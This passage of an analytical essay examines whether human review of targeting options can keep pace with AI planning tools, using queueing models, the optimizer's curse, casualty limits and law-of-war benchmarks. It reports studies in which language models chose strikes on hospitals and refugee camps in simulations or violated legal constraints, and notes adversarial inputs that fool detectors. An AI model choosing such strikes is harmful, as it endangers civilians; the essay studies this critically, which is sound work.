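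The team also lacked more than time. For most of those eight hours, they interpreted what they saw to fit their initial story, so when men loaded the car's boot, they took the cargo for explosives. With another eight hours, the same people might have gathered more apparent confirmation. The supporting drone crews could add context only through a secure chat channel, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. One of the car's stops was at a compound that housed an office of an aid group, Nutrition and Education International. Central Command learned this only later, though a good database of aid offices might have raised doubt that morning.

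Said called the Kabul strike very unusual and advised against drawing conclusions from it about the wider drone programme. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* objected that his own account raised profound questions about the programme's underlying methods. If the objection is right, giving the same teams more time to use the same methods would help less than Stewart and Hinds suggest.

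### What better data could shorten

Software can make most lookups almost instant, and it can search recorded video far faster than people can. It could also help with live observation. A program that looked for people in the Kabul video might have flagged the child whom the humans missed, and two minutes would have been ample time. Stewart and Hinds themselves accept that collecting information faster and more widely could protect civilians.

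Software cannot shorten the time it takes to observe how people live. Six drones that follow one man for eight hours can collect 48 hours of video, but they still show only eight hours of his life. However, a force can do much of the observation before anyone proposes a strike. If it has known about the fuel depot for months, it may already have a good record of when the villagers come and go, so the staff only have to confirm that the pattern still holds. This weakens the claim that commanders must always slow down at the time of the decision, at least for fixed targets in places where life is fairly stable. In Kabul, earlier observation would not have helped much, because the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city.

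The DASH tools produced lists of alternatives in seconds, so needing time to think of alternatives is no longer a strong reason to wait. But most of the alternatives Stewart and Hinds have in mind take time to carry out, because troops have to drive to a new position or families have to pack and leave. Quéguiner describes reports from Lebanon in 2006 that Israeli forces warned some residents only two hours before a threatened attack. A warning can also come too early. NATO warned the Yugoslav authorities about the Belgrade television tower on 12 April 1999 and bombed it on 23 April, by which time people no longer believed the threat.

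Waiting can also lead to deaths. Less than 24 hours after the Kabul strike, militants fired rockets at the airfield from the compound where the surveillance had begun. Stewart and Hinds cite a planning manual that calls for thorough planning when "there is no advantage to acting more quickly", and their argument is strongest under that condition. The condition holds for much of the planning that AI now speeds up, including cases where a force hurries only because its software is fast.

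### Judging a plan without having drafted it

Stewart and Hinds are surely right that planners learn from planning, but that doesn't mean only someone who drafted a plan can judge it. Commanders have always approved plans that their staffs wrote, and judges rule on events they had no part in. Drafting a plan can even make it harder to judge, because people grow attached to their own interpretation. The Kabul strike team had built their case piece by piece, and an outsider might have questioned it sooner. The investigation into the strike recommended new procedures to counter confirmation bias.

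Eisenhower's remark also fits some decisions better than others. A staff that has planned a river crossing can improvise when the ford turns out to be mined, because it remembers the alternatives and why it rejected them. That knowledge matters a great deal during a long operation, but less when deciding whether to bomb one depot, where the commander mainly needs to know what is there, who is nearby and how losing it would affect the enemy.

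To judge a plan, an officer needs to know which assumptions it depends on, which alternatives the planners rejected, and what new fact would change the answer. Officers usually learn this by drafting the plan, but they can also learn it by questioning the plan. If a machine drafted it, someone on the staff must have learned it well enough to answer. With the depot, asking how the software counted civilians would have revealed the missing queue. Questioning is probably quicker than drafting, but Stewart and Hinds do not measure either, and they do not show how much understanding a reviewer loses by starting from a finished plan.

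### No minimum review time

Articles 51, 57 and 82 of Additional Protocol I set no minimum time for reviewing an attack. A commander may meet every duty in two minutes when the target is a tank in the desert, but may fail to meet them after a day spent reviewing a strike on a depot without sending a drone to observe it.

The law requires inquiry, and the amount depends on what is feasible. The experts at Gisel's meeting agreed that someone must assess proportionality for every target of opportunity as well as for every planned attack. One of them said that, in his experience, forces had called off more attacks on targets of opportunity than they had carried out. The experts made more allowance for soldiers under fire, who often cannot raise their heads to look for civilians and can do little more than a quick mental calculation. But a headquarters that sends them artillery support can usually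 make a hasty but proper assessment.

Quéguiner accepts that targets that appear suddenly call for a faster analysis based on criteria set in advance, as long as it still allows practical precautions. But he cites Human Rights Watch's finding that American forces in Iraq in 2003 usually estimated civilian harm fairly well for planned targets and did much worse for those that appeared suddenly, often with disproportionate results.

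Lack of time can excuse a commander from checks that were impossible, but it does not make an unverified target lawful. If serious doubt remains about whether a building is a military objective, the commander must find out more or not attack it. The treaty has no such explicit presumption for doubts about proportionality, although the ICRC's 1987 commentary, which Gisel quotes, holds that civilian interests should prevail when there is reason to hesitate.

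The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* goes further than the treaty's wording. It calls for "sufficient time and space" for human deliberation, without specifying how much time, and states that people must make the legal determinations themselves. They may use software to inform those decisions, but a single system's output is unlikely to be enough to establish that a target is lawful. This leaves open how far software could help with the weighing, for example by scoring proportionality.

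Faster software may increase what the law requires. Quéguiner ties the duty to verify to the best means reasonably available. Once a staff can search a month of drone footage in a minute, it can no longer claim the search was infeasible. It would then have to run the search, and someone would have to review the results.

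## What it means for evaluation to keep pace

A staff keeps pace if it evaluates every option it adopts, makes the comparisons the choice requires, and finishes while the option is still useful. Keeping pace does not require evaluating every option generated, because software can produce more than a staff will ever use.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a paper on human review of AI output, states the basic limit as

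*V* × *L* ≤ *C*,

where *V* is the number of items that need review in a given period, *L* is the reviewer time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. An officer who spends four minutes on each option can get through fifteen in an hour. That is the officer's review capacity, the number of options a staff can properly evaluate in a given time. The four minutes are an assumption, which the calculations below keep for simplicity. Four minutes would be ample for a tank in open desert but far too short for the fuel depot, which took the staff an hour and a half of work on top of the surveillance.

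### How a backlog builds

If sixteen options an hour reach an officer who can review fifteen, the backlog grows by one every hour. Delays become serious even at rates well below fifteen an hour, because options do not arrive evenly. Several may arrive within a minute, and the officer could not have reviewed them during an earlier quiet spell.

The simplest model in queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, assumes that options arrive at random moments and that one officer reviews them in order. Review times follow what mathematicians call an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. As long as arrivals stay below capacity, the average time from an option's arrival to the end of its review, in hours, is

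time = 1 / (reviews per hour − arrivals per hour).

For an officer who can review fifteen options an hour, this gives:

| Options arriving per hour | Share of the officer's time in use | Average number waiting or under review | Average time until the review ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 2 | 12 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 4 | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 14 | 1 hour |
| 14.5 | 97% | 29 | 2 hours |
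| 16 | 100% | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Going from 12 arrivals an hour to 14 adds a sixth to the workload and triples the delay. Suppose each option concerns a missile launcher that will move in half an hour. At 12 arrivals, about 22 percent of the launchers would move before the officer finished reviewing the options for them, and at 14 about 61 percent would. These figures are long-run averages, and a short burst of work may end before delays reach them. But a burst also causes delays. If thirty options arrive at once, the officer finishes the last one two hours later.

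The mix of easy and hard cases also affects delay. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average time from arrival to decision at 12 arrivals an hour would fall from 20 minutes to 12. If instead nineteen options in twenty took two minutes and the twentieth took 42, the average review would still last four minutes, but the average time to a decision would rise to 50 minutes because easy options would wait behind hard ones. Targeting probably looks more like the second case, with many tanks in the desert and an occasional depot beside a village. A staff can reduce the delay by sending hard cases to a separate reviewer.

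### Reviewers under load

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies this mathematics to an office where AI writes first drafts, people review them, and errors the reviewers miss come back as extra work. In its main example, a task takes an hour by hand and, on average, 51 minutes with AI. Most AI-assisted tasks need only half an hour of review, but 15 percent come back for long repairs. Despite the lower average, these repairs make the queue longer unless the team would be busy more than about three-quarters of the time working by hand. AI can help an overloaded team keep up only if review and expected repairs together take less human time than doing the job by hand. Faster drafting does not change this condition, because the model already assumes that drafting takes almost no time.

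Their other main result concerns how carefully people check. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a busy reviewer has a reason to let more drafts through unread. The reviewer checks a draft only if the risk of an error exceeds

threshold = *θ* / (*κ* × *K*),

where *θ* is the cost of the delay that a unit of review time causes, *κ* is how quickly review finds errors, and *K* is the loss from an error that gets through. In one of their examples, risky drafts become more common, the queue lengthens, and the threshold rises from about 11 percent to about 33 percent. The team therefore checks a smaller range of drafts just when more of them are dangerous.

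Both results are theoretical and use no field data. The second also depends on whose losses the reviewer counts in *K*. A programmer who misses a bug may have to fix it later, but wrongly bombing a house creates no such work for the targeting staff. Officers who thought only of their own workload would therefore set *K* much too low.

Naito cites some evidence from research on patent examiners. After promotions reduced the hours they had for each application, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid. Fatigue can also reduce capacity during a long operation. According to *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019), a survey of queueing research, human operators' efficiency varies with arousal and tiredness. Someone who completes fifteen reviews an hour at the start of a shift might complete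 ten by the end.

Naito argues that hiring cannot keep up for long with a workload that compounds. If the workload grows 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers is enough for only 2.6 years. But that argument concerns institutions such as patent offices and courts, which must accept submissions from anyone. A military staff gets its options from its own software, and the commander can order the staff to produce fewer.

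### From 400 times faster to 2.3

The Air Force's 400-fold figure from DASH-2, where people drafted three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools ten in about eight seconds, leaves out the time needed to judge the plans. Adding four minutes of review for each plan gives:

| Who drafts | Plans | Drafting | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 16 minutes | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| AI | 3 | about 2 seconds | 12 minutes | about 12 minutes |
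| AI | 10 | about 8 seconds | 40 minutes | about 40 minutes |

The whole process is 2.3 times faster when AI generates the same three plans. But a commander who asks AI for ten plans and has each one reviewed waits longer than one who has people write three.

Fast drafting helps less when reviews are more careful. If each review takes one minute, AI makes drafting and reviewing three plans more than six times faster. If each review takes half an hour, the gain is only about 18 percent. Drafting and reviewing ten AI plans takes less time than doing the same for three human ones only if each review takes less than about two and a quarter minutes.

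The assumption of equal review times probably overstates the AI's advantage. Officers who drafted a plan already know its weak points, and if this cuts the review of each human plan to one minute, the human total is 19 minutes and the gain falls to 1.6. Other assumptions understate the AI's advantage. A reviewer can reject a plan within seconds if it breaks the rules of engagement, and near-identical plans can share one estimate of civilian harm. Ten officers could review ten plans in parallel and finish in four minutes, although someone would then have to compare the plans without having studied them all.

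None of this helps enough with the largest outputs. Henley reported that one company's hour of work in DASH-2 produced 6,000 solutions. Reviewing them all at four minutes each would take 400 hours. Reviewing only the top-ranked solution to each of the roughly 20 problems would take 80 minutes, so staffs will be tempted to do that.

### Reviewing only the top-ranked option

There is a reasonable case for reviewing only the best plan in each batch. A commander needs reasons for what the force does, and studying plans that nobody will carry out seems wasteful. With this approach, the human process in DASH-2 would take 20 minutes and the AI process about four.

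However, the ranking depends on a judgement made by whoever chose the formula. The formula may weigh civilian lives against aircraft, fuel and delay, or leave civilians out altogether, as the Swedish planning program did. A commander who reviews only the top-ranked plan is relying on that formula to reject all the others. This is less of a problem if the commander helped to set the formula and knows what it omits.

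The law also calls for some comparison, because attackers must choose the less harmful of two methods or targets that offer a similar advantage. An officer who has seen only the first plan cannot know whether the fourth would destroy the depot equally well and spare the houses. The comparison can be much narrower than a full evaluation, since the officer mainly needs to know each alternative's expected harm and advantage. If that took half a minute for each of the nine other plans, the whole process would take under nine minutes, still far less than the human one.

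But a half-minute comparison has to rely on the software's own estimates, and choosing the best of many estimates introduces an error. Suppose that ten plans for a strike would each kill six civilians on average. The software's estimates scatter around six with a standard deviation of two, and they are as likely to be too high as too low. The commander picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which will usually be an underestimate. On average, the lowest of three such estimates is about 4.3 deaths and the lowest of ten is about 2.9, although the chosen plan would still be expected to kill six.

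Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it occurs even when no individual estimate is biased. The figures above follow from their calculations, which Ben-Haim reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019). If the options are equally good and their errors are independent, the estimate for the option that looks best is too favourable by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and by 1.54 with ten. With 300 options, roughly the number per problem in DASH-2, the lowest estimate in the example would be close to zero deaths. The effect should be smaller in real lists, because many of the 300 options are variants of each other and share errors.

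Errors shared by every plan can be just as dangerous as the curse, though they do not cause it. If the software overlooked the villagers queuing for heating oil when it assessed each plan for the depot, the ranking might stay the same even though all the estimates were too low.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the choice itself may be perfectly good and that the mistake is to believe its estimate. In the example all ten plans are equally deadly, so the commander loses nothing by picking one over another. When options do differ, the best one usually has the highest estimate. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler found that the best came out highest 73 percent of the time. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised their figure for the average overestimate in this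 case from 0.22 to 0.54 standard deviations.

A commander also uses the estimate to judge proportionality, which depends on the expected harm itself and not on whether another plan would be worse. This can make an error more serious than it would be for a business, which may only be disappointed later if it chooses an investment on an inflated estimate. A commander who would accept three deaths to destroy the depot, but not six, would approve the plan because of an estimate of 2.9, even if that estimate was too low. Reviewing the top-ranked plan therefore has to include a new estimate based on new information, such as footage from another drone flight, because checking the software's arithmetic would not correct the error.

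The curse can also lead to a worse choice when the software has better data on some options than others. Suppose one plan covers a well-observed site and will kill five people, and the software estimates this correctly. A second plan covers a site that nobody has watched for weeks. It will kill six people, but the software's estimate has a standard deviation of three, so the second plan will look safer 37 percent of the time. If the list contains ten such poorly observed plans with independent errors, at least one will look safer than the first plan 99 percent of the time. A longer list can therefore make a commander more likely to choose a plan for a place the force knows little about.

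Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with what the analyst knew beforehand. If past plans of this kind killed six people on average, and their true results varied about as much as the software's errors, an estimate of three deaths should be raised to 4.5. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities would come from. An armed force could get them by comparing its past estimates with the deaths that investigators later confirmed, but only if it investigates enough of its strikes.

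A sensible compromise is to screen the whole list for expected harm, correct the estimates, and fully evaluate a shortlist of about three. That brings the total back to about 12 minutes plus the screening, which is still much faster than the human process, though by far less than a factor of 400.

### What a commander can do with the time

The 2.3-fold gain could be valuable for protecting civilians. Suppose a commander has 28 minutes before a target moves. If staff spend 16 minutes drafting three plans, they have 12 left to judge them, or four per plan. If AI drafts the plans instead, they have more than nine minutes for each. This is the best argument for speed, because it gives staff more than twice as long to review the plans before the same deadline.

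More options can help too. If each plan independently has a 10 percent chance of avoiding civilian deaths altogether, the chance that at least one does so is 27 percent with three plans and 65 percent with ten. *Warriors and War Algorithms* (Thorne, 2020), written by an Air Force officer at the Naval War College, made an early version of this argument. Thorne expected AI to help staffs find the ethically best option instead of settling for an adequate one, partly by predicting harm more accurately. The paper also recounts a former Marine's view that better tools might have stopped a unit from killing a man whose shoe they mistook for a grenade. In such a case the soldiers need help within a second or two, which is too fast for staff deliberation.

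A staff that reviews its options too slowly may lose track of the enemy's launcher, and the enemy may use it to kill soldiers or civilians an hour later. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command said that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) quotes him as adding that the tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that humans always make the final decisions.

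Whether AI gives commanders more time for judgement depends on how they use the minutes it saves. In the 28-minute example, a commander who asks for ten AI plans instead of three leaves 2.8 minutes for each, less than the staff had before. A commander who asks for three plans but moves the strike forward by 16 minutes leaves the review as long as it was. The software permits all of these choices. Cooper's statement covers the speed of the decision but not how much of the time saved went into checking targets.

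Staffing reports from the same war are not encouraging, because the number of targets to review rose while one group that could have helped review them shrank. The Independent reported that hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the first strikes, and that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, with only a handful of positions restored during the operations. That team was only part of the command's review capacity, so these figures do not show how long anyone spent on a target.

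### Checking the machine

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that AI saves time, even for commanders who want to use that time for judgement. Their example is nuclear early warning, where a missile typically takes less than thirty minutes from launch to impact. They call this scarcity of time inherent because events impose it and the defenders cannot extend it. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that software will recognise a launch sooner and give leaders more of those minutes to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that someone has to check the software's answer first, for three reasons.

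- A high accuracy rate does not tell an officer whether this particular alarm is real. A detector that took one reading a minute and raised a false alarm once in a million readings would still raise one about every two years.
- Machine-learning systems sometimes make mistakes that a person would not. Researchers have exposed such weaknesses by deliberately constructing inputs that fool the software.
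- Officers often cannot find out why the software reached its conclusion, and trying to understand it takes more time.

They conclude that these checks could take as much time as AI saves, or more. They measure neither quantity, so they show only that this is possible. They also need to compare the checks with existing practice. Officers already have to confirm alarms from radar and satellites, so only the additional checks count against the time AI saves. If the software gave the alarm three minutes earlier and needed two more minutes of checking than the old system, leaders would still gain a minute.

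Scientists have begun to face a similar problem. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Those who reported a net saving of time put it at just under seven hours a week on average. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reported that nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of the gain on verifying AI output. Checking therefore reduced the time saved but did not generally eliminate it.

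Codreanu and colleagues also found that bottlenecks were moving from analysis to experiments and validation, and the scientists reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses. These findings are self-reported. Hypotheses also differ from targets, because a scientist can leave an idea untested for a year without hurting anyone and would gain little by declaring it true to clear the backlog. The survey supports the claim that faster generation produces a backlog, but it offers no evidence on whether people under military pressure would approve options just to clear one.

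### Haste of one's own making

Amoroso and colleagues contrast the nuclear case with induced scarcity, a shortage of time that one's own side creates. They draw on news reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza, where a reviewer could have spent ten more minutes on a name without risking an incoming missile strike. An anonymous source in those reports described pressure to keep up with the software and said officers believed their superiors judged them by the number of targets they produced.

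To tell the two kinds of scarcity apart, the staff can ask what would happen if they took another hour. The scarcity is inherent if a launcher would fire, and induced if a daily total would be lower. Competition between armies makes the distinction less clear. Each side speeds up because it fears the other will, until commanders on both sides face a fast enemy and a real deadline. The scarcity is then inherent for the commander in the field, although the two governments created it. An agreement between them might relieve it, but a commander who slowed down alone would be taking a serious risk.

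The question is whether a force can cite its own choice to move quickly as a legal defence. What counts as a feasible precaution depends on the circumstances, so a lawyer defending a hurried strike could argue that the pace of the campaign was one of them. Amoroso and colleagues argue that the reported practice in Gaza violated the duty to take precautions, but they infer this directly from the reports and do not examine that defence.

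The defence seems weak when the hurry served no military purpose. If the only obstacle to a second drone flight was a quota, the flight was practically possible and the commander preferred not to wait for it. Similarly, a driver who leaves home late may not speed through a school zone to make up the time.

Lack of time is a stronger excuse for not evaluating targets when speed itself brings an advantage. An army that hits twenty command posts in one night may stop the enemy from regrouping, and would lose that advantage if it reviewed two posts a day. A commander can legitimately give weight to this. But an attacker who plans such a night usually chooses the date, and can have the staff evaluate the twenty posts in the weeks before. The excuse then applies mainly to targets that appear after the operation has begun, and to last-minute checks that nobody could have made earlier.

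A shortage of reviewers raises a similar problem. The law presumably sets no minimum number of targeting officers, just as it does not require the best surveillance equipment. But if an army's software proposes a hundred targets a day and its staff can properly evaluate only ten, the army has no obligation to attack the other ninety. It can leave them until its staff have time to evaluate them.

The answer may also differ by rank. If superiors allow a junior officer twenty seconds per target, the officer has too little time and may have no power to change that. The commander who set the pace can change it, and the duty to take precautions applies to those who plan and decide on attacks as well as those who carry them out.

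## Whether machines can do the legal and ethical weighing

Human review capacity would matter much less if software could both generate and evaluate options. A second program could check each proposed strike against the law and pass on only the lawful ones within seconds. This is the most direct challenge to premise 2, which holds that evaluation takes human time.

Whether it succeeds depends on which part of evaluation the software takes over. There are three jobs:

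- factual checks, such as whether a building is on the no-strike list;
- estimates, such as how many people are likely to be inside at two in the morning;
- weighing, such as whether their deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

An officer can check what software reports about a building by looking it up, and investigators can check its estimate of civilian harm by counting the dead after a strike. A single strike proves little about an estimate, but if the software gave a 10 percent chance of civilians being present at each of a hundred targets, civilians should have been present at about ten. But counting the dead cannot show that the harm was "excessive".

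At the fuel depot, software that did the lookups and the weighing instantly would give the commander an answer only about 4 percent sooner, because watching the site took most of the 38 hours. But the staff would save an hour and a half of work per target, two-thirds of it from the weighing, and could handle many more targets.

### Arkin's ethical governor

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, the roboticist Arkin made an influential early case for building the law of war into machines. He hypothesized that "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". His case rests partly on human weakness. According to French and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* (2022), Arkin cited surveys in which military personnel admitted to unethical views about obeying the laws of war, and he argued that rage and fear overcome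 even trained soldiers.

Arkin and his colleagues built a prototype "ethical governor" and ran it in simulation. The governor sits between the part of a robot that proposes to fire and the weapon, and it works in four stages.

1. It checks whether the robot has identified the target with enough confidence. Operators set the required level before the mission.
2. It compares the situation with a store of prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules of engagement. One of them forbids attacking a target close to a cultural landmark. If any prohibition applies, the governor blocks the shot.
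3. It checks whether the mission's orders require lethal force against this target, and blocks the shot if they don't.
4. It searches for the firing position that would destroy the target with the least surrounding harm. If even that harm is too high for the target's military importance, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon will do, it holds fire.

Arkin designed the governor for autonomous robots, but a similar filter could check the output of planning software. Computers are well suited to comparing a situation with stored prohibitions. Estimating harm is harder, and Arkin's team acknowledged assuming that machines would eventually identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle. The weighing consists of a single comparison in the last stage, where the program checks the expected harm against a limit that a person has to set.

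French and Lindsay reply that human faults get into software through its designers and its data. One of their examples is Watson for Oncology, IBM's cancer adviser, which reportedly suggested treating a severely bleeding lung cancer patient with a drug that carries a warning about fatal haemorrhage. Engineers and doctors had trained it on invented patients, so its advice may have reflected those doctors' preferences. An AI legal reviewer trained on invented strikes could likewise learn the opinions of the lawyers who wrote the answers.

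French and Lindsay accept that AI would not necessarily make worse decisions than people. They would still use it to generate options and leave the decisions to humans, which produces the backlog.

### How well language models apply the law

Programmers had to translate each of Arkin's prohibitions into formal logic. A language model can read the treaty, the rules of engagement and the strike file in ordinary language and write a memo that applies each legal test to the depot. Published experiments give only indirect evidence of how good such a memo would be.

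*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models, most of them small or old, on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics. The best two, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, averaged 95.4 percent, and the weakest averaged 81.1 percent. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33 percent. One question describes an attack that would bring a significant military advantage and probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer by recognizing the rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive.

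*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set nine models a harder test, asking them to recommend military action in 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. The scenarios included dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Experts in military law wrote checklists, and three language models used them to grade the answers. Where a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6 complied with it 92 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 percent. Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, complied 31 percent of the time. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent of the total.

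Models that recognised more of the constraints also complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations occurred because the model missed a constraint, such as a hospital's protected status. That is encouraging for machine review, because a second program instructed to look for hospitals might catch those the first missed. But the strongest models made subtler mistakes, and sometimes misjudged proportionality when a scenario had several competing objectives.

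The same experiments suggest that speeding up a model can reduce its legal accuracy. When Li and colleagues compressed the small Llama model to make it run faster, its average decision time fell from about 27 seconds to 17, and its compliance fell from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. This matters most for units that must run their software on a field computer without a connection to a large model.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) studied how models behave over the course of a crisis by running 90 simulations, 30 with each of three models. In each simulation, a single model played all six nations in an air conflict for 14 turns. Every nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, ranging from diplomacy to strikes. The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use (civilian and military) sites,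 such as a railway station.

| Model | Runs with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per run | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a fixed casualty figure based on past wars, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average figure per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so the models accepted more harm as the crisis went on.

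Half of the 30 actions available in the simulations were strikes, which may have encouraged violence. The simulations also had no human players for comparison, so they can't be used to test Arkin's claim that machines would behave better than soldiers. Assuming every nation used all its actions, even LLaMA-3.1 struck a civilian target in only about one action out of seventy.

A fixed rule against attacking such places, like the ones in Arkin's governor, would have blocked all of those civilian strikes. The dual-use strikes, by contrast, require legal and ethical weighing. The models chose nearly the same number of them, and Drinkall's measures do not show which were excessive.

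In all three studies, the models answered questions or chose actions themselves. A model might do better at reviewing someone else's strike proposal, since it could concentrate on finding faults. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and stronger ones have come out since.

### Two commanders and one estimate

Suppose software estimates that a strike on the depot would kill four civilians and delay the enemy's tank attack by two days. Two commanders accept both figures, but the first would tolerate up to three civilian deaths for each day of delay, and the second only one. For a two-day delay, the first commander's limit is six deaths and the second's is two, so the first approves the strike and the second refuses.

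Real commanders do not use a fixed rate like this, and a day of delay can matter far more in one week than in the next. But even in this example, the most favourable case for calculation, someone must choose the rate first, and nothing about the depot determines it. Both commanders may be reasonable, since the law leaves a range of acceptable answers.

A program trained on the first commander's past decisions would approve the strike, and one trained on the second's would refuse it. A program trained on both might give a 50 percent chance that the strike is proportionate, but that figure would only measure how divided the commanders are. More data would improve the program's predictions of what commanders will say, but neither commander could use those predictions to determine whether four deaths are too many.

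The disagreement does not rule out automation. If the law accepts either answer, a program that always stayed within the acceptable range would do no worse than a reasonable commander. It would also be consistent, whereas at present the villagers' lives may depend on who is on duty that night. But whoever chose the rate would in effect have decided thousands of strikes without seeing any of them.

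Some legal scholars object to how machines assess proportionality, not only to the results. They argue that proportionality requires someone who understands the war and the value of a human life to judge the particular attack, and that a prediction from past cases is not such a judgement, even when it matches a good commander's conclusion. A commander who receives the verdict "proportionate" only has to accept or reject it, and may never reason through the question.

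Part of this objection is weaker than it once was, because it applies better to a program that outputs only a probability than to a language model that can discuss the watchmen and the heating-oil queue. Still, the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. The other part of the objection is that only a being who can die can weigh lives. No test result could refute that, but people who care mainly about how many villagers survive may not find it decisive.

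*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) focuses more on how commanders respond to numerical estimates. A first estimate can act as an anchor, so a commander who has read "four deaths" may stay close to four even after new footage shows a crowd. Dorsey also argues that proportionality assessments are meant to be difficult because so much depends on them, so a tool that makes them feel easy may remove a useful difficulty. She does not measure either effect, and a human analyst's estimate could anchor a commander just as firmly, but software would spread the problem to many more decisions.

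*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) compares trusting such scores to the American use of body counts in Vietnam. Robert McNamara's Pentagon treated the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress, and units exaggerated it to please their superiors. A general who later studied the war found that only 2 percent of American commanders had considered it an effective measure. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, points out that COA-GPT's scores likewise do not measure harm to civilians. He accepts that planners need numbers to work out how large a force to send, but he worries that a precise score gives commanders a false sense of objectivity.

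Programmers could fix the omission by adding civilian deaths to the score. But the body count also failed because people distorted it once their superiors rewarded it. A search for plans with low estimated harm could distort the new score even if nobody is dishonest, because it would tend to select plans whose harm had been underestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

### Casualty limits set in advance

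People could instead do the weighing beforehand. Senior commanders and lawyers might spend weeks deciding how much harm to accept for each type of target, and the software would only apply their decision. The United States and some of its allies have used a simple version of this, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Dorsey explains that a commander could authorise a strike without higher approval if the expected number of civilian deaths was below the cut-off. American doctrine had dropped the value by 2018.

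This arrangement has the advantage of giving the hardest question to people who have time to think about it. However, a limit on deaths doesn't account for a strike's military value. If the limit is five, a strike that kills four people is allowed whether it delays the tanks by two days or by two hours. Officers could write separate limits for depots, bridges and command posts, but the value of a target can change overnight, for example when the enemy loses its only other bridge.

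A limit on expected civilian casualties is more useful for deciding who must review a strike, which was the purpose of the American cut-off. Commanders can also safely use a limit to rule strikes out, as NATO did in Libya with its policy of "zero expectation" of civilian casualties, because holding fire cannot break the proportionality rule. But approving a strike because it falls below the limit is not safe in the same way, because nobody has compared the harm with what that strike would achieve.

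Approval by limit is even riskier when the list of options is long. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the limit is five civilian deaths, every plan would kill six, and the estimates have a standard deviation of two. A single plan then has a 31 percent chance of being estimated below the limit. With ten plans and independent errors, the chance that at least one is estimated below it rises to about 97 percent. Software that keeps searching for a plan with a low enough estimate will therefore nearly always find one, even though every plan would actually exceed the limit.

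### Checking the machine reviewer

If software reviews the options, someone has to check that it reviews them well. An officer who repeats every review saves no time. A second program could check the first, but then someone would have to check the second program, and so on.

Testing before a war offers a way out of this regress. Lawyers can run the reviewer on thousands of past and invented cases, debate its answers without time pressure, and measure how often it is wrong. Officers already rely on altimeters and weapon tables because of earlier testing, without retesting them on each mission.

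Suppose 100 of 1,000 options are unlawful. In tests, the reviewer has caught 90 percent of unlawful options and wrongly rejected 5 percent of lawful ones. If it performs equally well in the field, it will reject 135 options and pass 865, of which ten are unlawful. The share of unlawful options falls from one in ten to about one in 87.

If people still evaluate each of the 865, the machine reviewer reduces their workload by only 13.5 percent. It can save more time only if commanders rely on its approvals.

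That seems defensible for factual checks, because a test can show that a program searches a no-strike list more reliably than a tired officer does. A test of weighing can show only that the program agrees with the people who wrote the answers. The testers could limit the program to cases on which nearly all officers and lawyers agree, and have it refer the rest to a commander. It might then handle a tank in the open desert or a lone fuel tanker in a crowded city, but it would refer the depot to the commander.

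Test results also apply only to situations like those in the test. A program tested on records of ordinary life in Kabul might have performed much worse during the evacuation.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to those of the planning software. If a second reviewer independently caught 90 percent of the remaining flaws, only one of the ten unlawful options would get through, but all ten would if it missed the same flaws as the first. At the depot, the planning software and every reviewer would work from the same nine-day-old image and have no information about the villagers who queue for heating oil. Buying the reviewer from a different company would help with faults in the model, but that reviewer would still lack this information.

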